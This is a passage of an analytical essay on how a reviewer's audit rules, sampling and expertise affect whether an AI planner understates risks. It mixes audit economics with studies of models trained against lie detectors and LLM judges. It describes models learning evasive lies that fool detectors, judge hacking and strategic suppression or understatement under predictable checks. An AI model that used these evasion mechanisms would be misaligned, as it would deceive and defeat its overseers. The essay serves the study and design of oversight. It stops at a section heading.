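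A planner could exploit a flaw in the stricter rule. An unsafe answer loses 2 points if the plan was correct but scores 0 if the plan was wrong. When an answer will be unsafe, this part of the reward therefore favours a plan that misdescribes the request, although a separate reward favours correct plans. A developer who penalised mismatches between a migration plan and its outcome would have to watch for the same effect.

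Even with complete checking, 28% of the labels on test prompts were wrong. These models had no obvious reason to mislabel most requests, so many of the errors probably reflect limited ability, which penalties alone may not fix.

### From a 4% audit rate to certainty

Experiments on people give some idea of how much a higher audit rate changes reporting. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with money from a national development programme. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, the 283 study villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that the agency would certainly audit their road.

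A separate team measured how much money went missing. Its engineers dug sample holes in the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and its surveyors collected local prices and asked what workers had earned. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village reported spending. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so the team built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

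The missing share of reported spending on the main road items was 27.7% in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4.8 percentage points in one analysis. When smaller structures such as culverts were included, the missing share fell significantly, from 29.1% to 19.9%. Olken's overall estimate is a drop of about eight percentage points.

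That is a modest response to a 25-fold increase in the audit rate. Olken attributes it to what the audits found and what followed. Auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but most faults were procedural, such as missing receipts or a tender held without written bids, and they rarely amounted to proof of theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main sanction came when auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In terms of the basic condition, q was close to 1, but detection power and the penalty remained low. Olken estimates that the missing share was about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. This fits a model in which the audit rate multiplies the penalty, though the experiment randomised the audits and not the elections.

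The audits also seem to have moved some of the corruption into hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. They checked only the accounts and the construction site. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. The average for all households was 30%. Officials may have hired relatives because those relatives worked harder, so Olken calls the evidence for nepotism suggestive.

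Even without the extra audits, villages cheated where checking was difficult. They reported prices accurately, and all the missing money came from inflated quantities. An outsider can check the price of gravel much more easily than the amount buried in a road.

In another part of the experiment, Olken had hundreds of invitations sent out for the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials hardly changed. Olken's explanation is that workers came to defend their own pay, but everyone could leave checking the materials to somebody else. Because materials made up most of the spending, the total amount missing hardly changed either.

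This displacement should carry over to a trained planner, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. If checks make false numbers less rewarding, other ways of making a plan look safe become relatively more rewarding, such as leaving a risk out, describing it vaguely, or being too optimistic in a claim that reviewers don't check.

The way the villages learned about the audits applies less well to a planner. The villages responded to an announcement, and those that had already had a first audit did no better than those still waiting for theirs. An audit rate has no effect on a planner's training until some of its claims fail a check. A developer can also announce checks in the prompt, but a planner may ignore them, as some models seemed to ignore the auditor notice in Ozer and Nti's study.

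### Claims outside the sample

A reviewer can only sample claims from a list, which auditors call the sampling frame. For a claim outside the frame, q and the expected penalty are both zero, so the pressure to understate equals the full approval gain. Checking other claims more often or raising the penalty doesn't change this.

Some claims, such as a very low risk of data loss, are outside the frame because nobody can find out in time whether they are true. Risks that the planner never mentions are also outside it, since there is no claim to sample. Auditors have the same problem with debts missing from a company's accounts, so they look for those debts in independent records, such as records of payments made after the end of the year. A reviewer could similarly start from a list of problems from earlier migrations and check whether the plan covers each one.

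Danish tax data suggest that people can be much more honest about income that others can verify. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. In an earlier working-paper version, Kleven and colleagues report that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties, such as employers, also reported to the authority, and on 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported.

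Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that people hid only about 2% of income overall. Nearly nine tenths of the hidden income came from the 5% that nobody else reported. The authority didn't randomly assign third-party reporting, so this contrast isn't an experimental result. People with a lot of self-reported income, many of them self-employed, may differ from wage earners in other ways.

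The migration plan has almost the same structure, since logs can confirm its 19 routine claims much as an employer's report confirms a salary. A planner could be honest about all 19, understate the risk of data loss every time, and still make accurate claims 95% of the time. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss the understated risk. Because the logs cover the routine claims, the reviewer can use all five checks on the remaining one, but this helps only if a check can establish whether that claim is true.

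Kleven and colleagues also found that people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year. Their explanation is that an audit makes people expect more audits. The tax authority also sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters that threatened an audit, and these had a larger effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit.

*Tax Audits as an Instrument to Deter Tax Evasion*, a review by Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), finds that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance, while audits by letter sometimes reduce it. One plausible reason is that a superficial audit shows taxpayers how much an auditor can miss. A planner that reasons about its reviewer might learn the same lesson, but a planner in the basic model can't, because a check that misses an understatement leaves it with the same reward as no check at all.

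Penalising a planner for false checkable claims may also make it honest about uncheckable ones, depending on what training changes. Suppose every understatement gains 0.3, and the reviewer checks half of the checkable claims and none of the others. The pressure to understate is then −0.188 on checkable claims and 0.3 on uncheckable ones. If the planner has one general habit of writing low figures, training responds to the average pressure, and the habit weakens when more than about 62% of the claims are checkable. If the planner treats the two kinds separately, the earlier formula applies to each. With a 10% starting rate of understatement and β = 0.05, the optimal rate is 0.3% for checkable claims and 98% for uncheckable ones.

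A developer can test which of these is closer to the truth by never penalising the planner in training for a chosen set of claims. The developer must know the correct answers to these claims, which could be failure rates from past migrations that the planner hasn't seen. If the planner becomes more honest about these claims too, the effect has carried over. The developer should repeat the measurement late in training, because a planner may start with one general habit and only gradually learn which claims never lead to a penalty.

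## Choosing which claims to check

A reviewer with time for five checks will often use them on the claims that look most dangerous, and the easiest way to find those is to read the planner's stated risks. The planner's own figures then determine which claims are checked, so a low stated risk wins approval and also makes a check less likely.

Suppose an honest migration plan states a high risk in 10 of its 20 claims, including the one about data loss, and a low risk in the other 10. The reviewer checks five of the high-risk claims, chosen at random, and no others. If the planner states the honest 1% risk of data loss, that claim has a 50% chance of being checked. If the planner states 0.1% instead, the claim counts as low-risk and the reviewer will not check it.

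The basic condition now needs two audit rates. If q_low is the chance of a check when the planner understates the risk, and q_high is the chance when it states the honest figure, then

**pressure = b − (q_low·d − q_high·f)wL**

With the earlier values (b = 0.3, d = 0.7, f = 0.05, w = 1 and L = 1.5), the planner loses nothing for the understatement but about 0.038 to false alarms for the honest claim. The pressure is 0.338, higher than the 0.3 it would face with no checks. Five checks spread randomly over all 20 claims would reduce the pressure to 0.056.

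Checks encourage understatement whenever the reviewer checks the honest figure more than d/f times as often as the low one. Here d/f is 14, so only an extreme rule for choosing claims would have this effect. With a weaker reviewer, who exposes 60% of false claims and condemns 20% of true ones, checking the honest figure more than three times as often is enough.

These figures assume that training applies each penalty to the claim that caused it. If the developer instead subtracts all the penalties from the reward for the whole plan, a check that moves off the data-loss claim falls on another claim, where it can also raise a false alarm. The pressure is then exactly 0.3, so the five checks don't change it.

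### Models that report what influenced their answers

The closest study of this effect concerns explanations of answers, so it applies to risks in plans only by analogy. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, called a factor, influenced its answer. In a mathematics problem, each number is a factor. A verifier can test a rating by changing that factor and seeing whether the answer changes. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that such a change alters the answer. Each test takes several queries to the model, so a verifier with a limited number of queries can test only some factors.

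For each tested factor, the verifier makes n changes and records the share D that altered the answer. If the model reported p, it loses (p − D)². This is a quadratic score, and the average loss is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The left-hand term is zero if the report is true. The other term is noise from the small number of changes, and it adds to the model's loss whatever the model reports. With an influence of 0.5 and three changes, a truthful report still loses 0.083 on average. If the report doesn't affect which factors the verifier tests, the noise is the same for every report and a truthful report scores best.

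This no longer holds under proportional auditing, where the verifier divides its tests in proportion to the importance the model reports. The verifier never tests a factor rated zero, so that factor doesn't lower the model's score. If the model truthfully reports a factor with an influence between 0 and 1, its score drops by at least the noise. No report can score above zero, so the model can't do better than rating every factor zero. Zhang and colleagues call this suppression.

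The result depends partly on the paper's convention that a verifier who receives all zeros runs no tests. A verifier could instead run the unused tests at random. But the model could still suppress a factor with a noisy influence by reporting another factor whose influence is certain, because the verifier would test the certain factor and the model would lose nothing.

One possible remedy, a bonus B for every tested factor that the model reported as important, would reward the model for claiming that irrelevant factors mattered. A factor with no influence would earn B − p² when tested, which is positive for any p between zero and the square root of B. For the same reason, a developer who rewarded a planner for each risk it disclosed should expect long lists of trivial risks.

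### How large a floor has to be

Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving a share α of the tests for factors chosen without regard to the report. The verifier can allocate the rest in proportion to reported importance. Every factor then has some chance of being tested, which they call a report-independent floor. A model that rates every factor zero now loses Δ² plus the noise whenever one of its factors receives a reserved test.

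They prove that truthful reporting beats rating everything zero once the floor α passes a threshold. If all factors have the same influence, the threshold is the noise divided by the sum of Δ² and the noise. With three changes per test, the threshold is about 4% for an influence of 0.9, 25% for 0.5, and 75% for 0.1. Small influences need a large floor because hiding them causes little error compared with the noise. With 30 changes per test, the threshold for an influence of 0.1 would fall to 23%. A planner's most important claims often concern small probabilities, so a reviewer who can only check them roughly may need a much larger floor than one who can measure them well.

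Zhang and colleagues then simulated a rational agent that chose the best-scoring report under each rule. They used influences measured on five commercial models, with 800 questions for each model. The questions came from four collections covering social bias, arithmetic, reading and general knowledge.

| Rule for choosing tests | Factors reported truthfully | Suppressed to zero | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
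| Proportional to the report | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 36.9% is a share of all factors, including those that had no influence and should have been rated zero. The bonus led the agent to inflate 63.1% of factors, the same share it reported truthfully without the bonus. This suggests that these 63.1% were the factors with no influence, and that proportional auditing made the agent suppress nearly every factor that did have influence.

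A 10% floor raised truthful reporting to about 98%, and two other standard scores gave the same result. The 98% figure may not apply to small risks, because the simulation contained no small influences. With only three changes per factor, the measured influence could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The theorem also compares truthful reporting only with rating everything zero. Zhang and colleagues tested partly distorted reports numerically and found that truthful reporting did better with a floor of at least 10%. In principle, slightly under-reporting a factor with above-average noise is still advantageous, because the chance of a test falls in proportion to the reduction while the added error grows only with its square. The floor limits under-reporting, but only a rule that ignores the report removes the incentive completely.

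### What real models did

The same five Qwen and DeepSeek models then chose from a menu of possible reports, including the truthful one and one that rated everything zero. They were told to maximise expected reward. When the menu showed each option's expected reward, they overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional auditing and the truth under report-independent auditing, but this mostly shows that they can identify the largest number in a list. When they saw only a description of the audit rule, they adapted far less and chose the truthful report much less often.

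When models played repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, proportional auditing led to more suppression, though Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. The models saw the feedback in their prompts and were not trained on the score. A planner trained on the score wouldn't need to work out the auditing rule.

Some models under-reported influences even without an incentive to do so. One question described an interview in which John did well on the mathematics and Helen did badly, and asked who was good at mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered John and rated identity as having zero importance, but its answer changed when the verifier altered the candidates' identities. Proportional auditing would never have tested that rating because it was zero.

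A planner has a stronger motive to understate than these models did. They gained from suppression only by avoiding noisy tests, which correspond to false alarms in a plan, whereas the planner also gains approval. But the avoidance motive can be enough to distort otherwise honest reports, even when there is nothing to gain from lying. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes creditors who may claim less than they are owed because proving a true claim costs too much.

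### Auditing the reports that favour the reporter

Economists have studied audits that depend on what is reported since the 1970s, and the rules they find optimal usually target reports that benefit the person making them. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models an investor who finances a firm's project when only the firm learns how much the project earned. The two sides can agree in advance to verify the earnings in some cases, at a cost.

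The firm must owe a fixed amount whenever its report is not verified. If the amount varied with the report, the firm would report whichever earnings required the smallest payment. To pay less than the fixed amount, the firm has to accept verification. Townsend showed that the best contract of this kind verifies only earnings below a cutoff, much like an ordinary loan with a bankruptcy procedure. Under this contract, the reports that lead to verification are fixed in advance, but he also showed that verifying at random can leave both sides better off.

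Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out the best random audits for someone collecting money from people whose wealth is unknown, such as a tax collector or, as in a Kurosawa film, brigands demanding tribute from a village. Suppose villages own either 100 or 300 coins, and the brigands want all 100 from a poor village and 200 from a rich one. An honest rich village keeps 100 coins. If it pretends to be poor, it keeps 200 when the brigands don't check and nothing when they do. The brigands must therefore check at least half of the villages that report 100 coins, but they never need to check a village that reports 300.

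Border and Sobel proved that this pattern holds for any number of wealth levels. They call a scheme audit efficient if no other scheme raises as much money with fewer audits. In every such scheme, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the collector never audits the highest report. An honest person never loses from an audit and often receives a rebate. Rebates let the collector demand more in advance, which makes a false report of low wealth more expensive without changing what honest people pay on average.

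Their proof assumes that audits never make mistakes, that people care only about their average outcome, and that the collector keeps to the announced audit rates. It also assumes that nobody can lose more than they own. Without that limit, the collector could set enormous penalties and audit hardly anyone. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) later showed that the search for the best scheme can be limited to a subset of the efficient schemes. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) extended the analysis to people who dislike risk and found that the best audits are also random in that case.

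A planner benefits from stating a low risk just as a taxpayer benefits from stating a low income, so these results imply that reviewers should check low-risk claims more often than high-risk ones. As under proportional auditing, the chance of a check depends on the stated risk, but here understating the risk raises that chance. High-risk claims need less checking because a planner loses some approval by stating a high risk, and so has little reason to exaggerate it.

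### Spreading checks to remove the best lie

A reviewer with a limited budget must decide how much more often to check each favourable report. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies applicants who report a type, such as an income bracket, to an agency that pays more for a higher reported type. An audit always exposes a false report, and the applicant then loses at least the payment. The agency commits to an audit rate for each type, and the applicants then settle on whichever stable pattern of reporting is worst for the agency.

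For an applicant who lies, a report is worth its payment minus the audit rate times the penalty. Everyone who lies chooses the report with the highest value, and everyone whose honest payment exceeds that value tells the truth. The agency therefore wastes audits if it lowers the value of one false report far below that of the others. Das and colleagues use this structure to build an algorithm that finds an audit rule within any chosen small margin of the best one. Its running time grows with the square of the number of types.

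An exact best rule may not exist. In one example, an applicant of the lower type receives 1 for an honest claim and 2 for falsely claiming to be the higher type, with a penalty of 4 if the false claim is audited. At an audit rate of 25%, lying and honesty are equally good for these applicants, and in the worst case they all lie. At any rate slightly above 25%, they are all honest. The agency can therefore always do a little better by moving closer to 25%, but it loses everything it gained if it reaches 25%. A developer should likewise set its audit rate somewhat above the break-even rate.

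Das and colleagues also find that the agency gains no advantage by adjusting its audit rates after seeing how many people chose each report, as long as penalties grow proportionally no faster than payments.

When the budget is too small to deter every lie, they show how to make the largest remaining gain from lying as small as possible. The reviewer raises the audit rate on the most profitable lie until its expected gain falls to that of the next one, then raises both rates together, keeping the two gains equal. Suppose a reviewer has a total audit probability of 25% to divide between two claims, and understating risk would gain the planner 0.3 on one and 0.1 on the other. An even split leaves a gain of 0.178 on the more valuable claim. Auditing that claim with a probability of about 22.8% and the other with 2.2% leaves a gain of 0.078 on each.

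*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) gives a formula for how much checking should increase as the reported value rises. In its example, students report their own scores on a home exam, between 0 and 1, and the teacher can retest some of them. The paper requires that honesty is always at least as good for the student as lying, that no honest student receives less than their true score, and that no grade falls below −ξ, where ξ is the largest allowed penalty.

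The teacher chooses a cutoff γ. Any student who reports γ or less receives γ without a test. For a higher report t, the teacher tests the student with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ)

A student who passes receives t, and one who fails receives −ξ. With γ = 0.5 and no negative grades, the teacher tests 44% of students who report 0.9 and 17% of those who report 0.6. If grades can fall to −1, these rates drop to 21% and 6%. At these rates, every false report above the cutoff earns the same average payoff, γ.

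Meir and colleagues prove that for any other rule satisfying their requirements, some choice of γ gives a rule in this family that needs no more tests and inflates grades by no more, whatever the distribution of scores. The drawback is that weak students receive higher grades than they deserve. On the distribution of SAT scores, the teacher can keep the average inflation below 0.05 by testing 20% of students. If some students deserve zero and grades can't be negative, the teacher can eliminate inflation only by testing everyone.

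The theorem requires tests that always reveal the true score. For noisy tests that are right on average, Meir and colleagues offer a different rule, under which a student who reports t is tested with probability t. An untested student receives t + 0.25, and a tested one receives twice the test result minus 0.75. If the true score is s, the expected grade is 0.25 + 2ts − t², which is highest when t equals s. Students therefore do best by reporting honestly, even though the tests are noisy and the report affects the chance of being tested, because the two grading formulas offset that effect. The rule requires a lot of testing, with half of all students tested if scores are evenly spread, and Meir and colleagues haven't proved that it is the best rule for noisy tests.

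### Moving five checks in the migration plan

In the migration plan with 10 high-risk and 10 low-risk claims, the reviewer can reverse the original rule by moving most checks to the low-risk claims. If the planner understates the data-loss claim, the low-risk group has 11 claims. The last column gives the optimal rate of understatement when the starting rate is 10% and β = 0.05.

| Five checks per plan | Chance of a check if honest | Chance of a check if understated | Pressure | Understatement rate |
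|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on high-risk claims | 50% | 0% | 0.338 | 99% |
| Four high-risk, one low-risk | 40% | 9% | 0.235 | 92% |
| Random over all claims | 25% | 25% | 0.056 | 25.5% |
| One high-risk, four low-risk | 10% | 36% | −0.074 | 2.5% |

The planner no longer gains from understating risk under the last rule, although the reviewer does no more work than before. If the developer adds up the penalties for the whole plan, the pressure becomes −0.055, so the planner still doesn't gain.

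The single check on high-risk claims keeps every claim in the plan open to a check. Without it, the planner could avoid scrutiny by exaggerating risks that hardly affect approval. For example, if the reviewer spent all five checks on low-risk claims, a planner with a disk-space risk that really is low would lose about 0.038 to false alarms by reporting it honestly, and nothing by calling it high-risk. With one check reserved for the high-risk group, the planner loses 0.095 on average by exaggerating and only 0.03 by reporting honestly.

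Border and Sobel's rebate wouldn't improve this rule, because the reviewer sometimes misses false claims. An understated data-loss claim would be checked and pass in about 11% of plans, compared with 9.5% for an honest one, so a reward for passing a check would slightly favour understatement.

The benefit also depends on how many claims state a low risk. In the original plan, the other 19 claims are all routine, so four checks on low-risk claims would reach an understated data-loss claim only 20% of the time. If the planner stated the data-loss risk honestly, the single high-risk check would always fall on that claim. The pressure would be 0.165, worse than under random checks. For such a plan, the reviewer should instead weight the checks by the harm a wrong claim could cause, whatever figures the planner gives.

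With a sharp line between high and low risk, a planner can also learn to state figures just on the side that receives fewer checks. Suppose the reviewer treats any stated risk above 0.5% as high and checks it 10% of the time, and that stating 0.6% instead of the true 1% raises the chance of approval from 50% to 65%. The understatement gains 0.15 and has an expected penalty of about 0.098, which leaves a net gain of about 0.05. The reviewer can remove this incentive by raising the audit rate gradually as the stated risk falls, much as Meir and colleagues' formula raises it with the reported score. If an honest statement of 1% keeps its 10% chance of a check, rates slightly above 15% for a stated risk of 0.6% and 29% for 0.1% make the expected penalty larger than the gain in both cases.

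## What a reviewer can detect: expertise relative to the planner

Checking the right claims deters understatement only if the reviewer can recognise a false one. In the migration example, the detection power d is 70% and the false-alarm rate f is 5%. A stricter reviewer raises both rates, and raising d without raising f takes more expertise.

### Strictness is no substitute for expertise

Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each claim looks and condemns every claim above a cutoff c. In the simplest model from signal detection theory, impressions of true claims follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of false claims follow the same curve, shifted up by an amount s. Then

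d = Φ(s − c) and f = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The shift s measures expertise, because it tells how different true and false claims look to this reviewer. The rates in the migration example correspond to s ≈ 2.17 and c ≈ 1.64.

The table keeps s fixed and changes only the cutoff. As before, the reviewer checks a quarter of claims, the approval gain is 0.3 and the penalty is 1.5.

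| True claims condemned (f) | False claims exposed (d) | d − f | Pressure to understate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.140 |
| 5% | 70% | 0.65 | 0.056 |
| 14% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.029 |
| 31% | 95% | 0.64 | 0.059 |
| 50% | 98.5% | 0.48 | 0.118 |

Making the reviewer stricter increases d − f until the false-alarm rate reaches about 14%, then decreases it. No cutoff raises d − f to 0.8, the level needed to make honesty the better choice. Reaching that level requires a reviewer who is better at telling true claims from false ones, with s rising to about 2.56.

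The planner can also lower s by describing a plausible rollback, which makes a false figure of 0.1% look less suspicious, even to a database engineer.

### Why detection falls during training

Detection power measured before training will usually overstate deterrence, because training shifts the planner towards the claims the reviewer misses.

Suppose the planner has ten ways to word the low risk figure, and all ten win the same approval if nobody checks them. A check exposes nine of the wordings 77% of the time and the tenth 7% of the time, for an average of 70%. The reviewer checks half of all claims. Before training, the planner understates the risk in 10% of plans and uses each wording equally often. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05, the optimal policy uses the hard-to-spot wording in about 77% of plans, because that wording still gains 0.285 after penalties. An estimate based on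 the average detection rate would instead have understatement falling to 0.3% of plans. A developer who measured detection again under the optimal policy would find that checks expose 7% of false claims.

A reviewer who lacks expertise misses the same kind of claim every time, so training can teach the planner to make more claims of that kind. Random sampling doesn't have this weakness, because the chance that a claim is checked doesn't depend on its wording. Perfectly checking a random 25% of claims initially catches as many false claims as checking every claim with a 25% detection rate. As training continues, the second method can catch fewer, because the planner can learn to word false claims in ways the reviewer misses.

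### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a model trains against a detector of known quality in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their dataset has about 65,000 cases, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one case, the assistant in an entertainment app has a log showing that a filter fault led it to recommend unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. In the lie, the assistant answers that nothing has and that app usage is up 12%.

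The detector was a small statistical model that took the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as input. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the cases and used it to label most of the rest. If it flagged an answer, a simulated expert always judged the answer correctly. If it didn't, a simulated cheap labeller preferred the lie. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1.

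In terms of the basic condition, the approval gain is 1, the penalty is 3, and the detector checks every answer. The false-alarm rate is effectively zero because the expert clears any honest answer that the detector flags. If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d on average. This is less than the 1 that an honest answer earns when d is above one third, so the basic model predicts honesty above that detection rate.

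That prediction failed badly in on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it writes itself. Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reward model trained on the labels scored the answers. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in the large majority of its answers. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, a lie from the original dataset would have earned 0.29 on average, far less than the truth, yet the trained model lied in 93% of its answers to 100 test questions. It lied in 8% when the detector caught 95% of lies. The paper gives the switch point as about 70% or 75% in the main text and about 60% in an appendix.

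Cundy and Gleave's description of the labels contains an error, but it doesn't explain the gap. They simulated choices between a lie and the truth with the logistic formula that reward models use. They say that labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, which is correct, and a detected lie over the truth about 5% of the time. The second figure should be about 12%, or σ(−2), because a detected lie has a reward of −1 and the truth has a reward of 1. The 5% figure fits a comparison between a detected lie and an undetected one, since σ(−3) is 4.7%. At 12%, the labels favour the truth on average once detection passes 38%, still far below 70%.

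The trained models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. One test question was whether anyone had independently verified a company's environmental claims, which were invented. The detector put the probability that a plain "yes" was a lie above 99.99%. One trained model answered that the claims came from public reports, were part of a verified corporate strategy, and needed no independent verification. The detector put the probability that this answer was a lie at 0.06%. Cundy and Gleave also fooled the detector with a lie they wrote themselves, using many words that are common in honest answers, such as "unfortunately".

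Other studies have also found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

### Exploration and the KL penalty

A lie that evades the detector has to occur during training before the reward can reinforce it. DPO, an off-policy algorithm, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never generates its own. With realistic detectors, the models that Cundy and Gleave trained this way lied less than 25% of the time, and the rate rose gradually as detection got worse. An 82% detector led to lies in 15% of answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that from one pair of answers per question, the model learns how often labellers prefer lies, but little about which lies escape detection. Detection measured before training is therefore a much better guide to the results of off-policy training than of on-policy training. However, off-policy methods usually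 produce less capable models.

The reward model matters for a similar reason. It learns to recognise evasive lies from examples, and a good detector leaves few of them in the data. Training the reward model better made matters worse here, although in other settings it reduces unearned reward. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the exact reward of each answer, it learned more precisely what the detector missed, and the detection rate needed to make the policy model honest rose from about 60% to about 75%.

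The KL penalty made a large difference with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, but mattered much less with one that caught 91%. With the weaker detector, the lying rate fell towards zero as the penalty's weight, β, increased. Below β = 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, the answers shrank to a template that began with a note about responding with caution and then cited vague "initial reports".

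The formula for the optimal policy suggests that the KL penalty wasn't the only protection against lying. At their default of β = 0.1, a reward gain of 1 multiplies the odds of an undetected lie by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reward model had reliably recognised evasive lies and training had reached its optimum, even a very rare lie could have become the usual response. The honest models were probably honest partly because the reward model couldn't yet identify which lies would escape detection, and a stronger reward model might remove that protection.

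These results come from one dataset, simulated labellers and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Tests of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. The lies also directly contradicted facts in the prompt, whereas a planner that changes a risk from 1% to 0.1% alters an estimate. The 70% threshold may not apply to plans, but the failure of the one-third prediction is a good reason to measure detection on what the planner writes late in training.

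### False alarms and random checks in the same experiment

On real data, the detector caught more lies when it was allowed to flag more honest answers by mistake. When Cundy and Gleave set it to flag 0.1% of honest answers, it caught about 68% of lies. At 1% it caught about 91%, and catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10%.

In the main experiment, false alarms only took up the expert's time. Cundy and Gleave also tried trusting the detector outright, so that every flagged answer scored −1 even if it was true. This would avoid about 48,600 expert reviews in a typical run. For moderately good detectors, preliminary results were similar to those of the main experiment, with mostly honest models at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but lying increased again above 90%.

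The basic condition doesn't predict that increase. Even with a detector that caught 99.8% of lies and flagged 25% of true answers, the average reward would be 0.5 for honesty and about −1 for lying. Cundy and Gleave suggest that punished true answers give the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector. If so, false alarms both make honesty less rewarding and make the detector's weaknesses easier to find during training.

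They also calculated when a detector is a better use of expert time than random checks. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on few labels catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of honest answers. Training it and reviewing what it flags takes 18,000 expert labels. Using those labels for random checks would catch only 15% of lies, and deterring lying requires catching one third. If half of the answers are lies, the detector in the main experiment takes 54,600 labels, and the same number of random checks would catch about 45% of lies, which is enough. (Some of the average rewards they print don't follow from their formula, but these conclusions do.) A detector is therefore most attractive when lies are rare, provided the model doesn't learn to evade it. A developer could guard against evasion by also sending the expert a small random share of unflagged answers.

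### Judges that accept more and more wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the fall in detection directly. Wang trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, and the only reward was the judgment of another model, which had the problem and the solution but no answer key. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, giving a false-alarm rate of 20%. The table shows the share of wrong answers that three of the judges rejected before training and in steps 101 to 150.

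| Judge | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 84% → 53% | 78% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 74% → 14% | 64% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 55% → 1% | 45% → 2% |

For the smaller model under the strongest judge, d − f started at 0.64 and, assuming false alarms stayed at 20%, fell to 0.33. That drop would roughly halve the expected penalty in the basic condition. The weakest judge ended up accepting almost everything. Typical accepted answers were fluent solutions with one mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

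Accuracy on new problems hardly improved under any judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained about 5 percentage points, so the judges were the reason it had hardly improved. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either kind of reward. The training had no KL penalty, which probably made the judges easier to exploit.

The study also tests whether a judge's performance depends on its own quality or on its lead over the model it judges. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead gave way about 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the lead determining how quickly a judge gives way. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, better judges were fooled less deeply, but 12 are too few to separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, so the study can't settle what happens when the planner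 is clearly more capable than the judge.

### Human evaluators with little time

In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported a similar effect in people. They gave evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long stories, or computer programs the models had written. After training on human feedback, the models convinced the evaluators more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of a standard training method.

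In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the method was standard. They found in the code that training cut each story to a short opening passage, usually too short to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story during training, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. When they reran the original setup, the trained model picked the same option, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. They then repeated one story experiment with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and both the reward and the true accuracy rose.

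Wen's team replied that cutting text is common in training software, and that hiding the story imitates people who have no time to read long documents. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentioned neither choice. Their own rerun covers only one experiment, includes no human evaluators, and changes several things at once. When they made the missing text unavailable again in their new setup, accuracy dropped, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return.

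The critique is convincing on its main point, that these experiments don't show how much ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. They better represent an extreme case in which the reviewer never sees the evidence and the model doesn't have it either. A migration planner that has read the logs could do better by being accurate, an option the original experiments mostly removed. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

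### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

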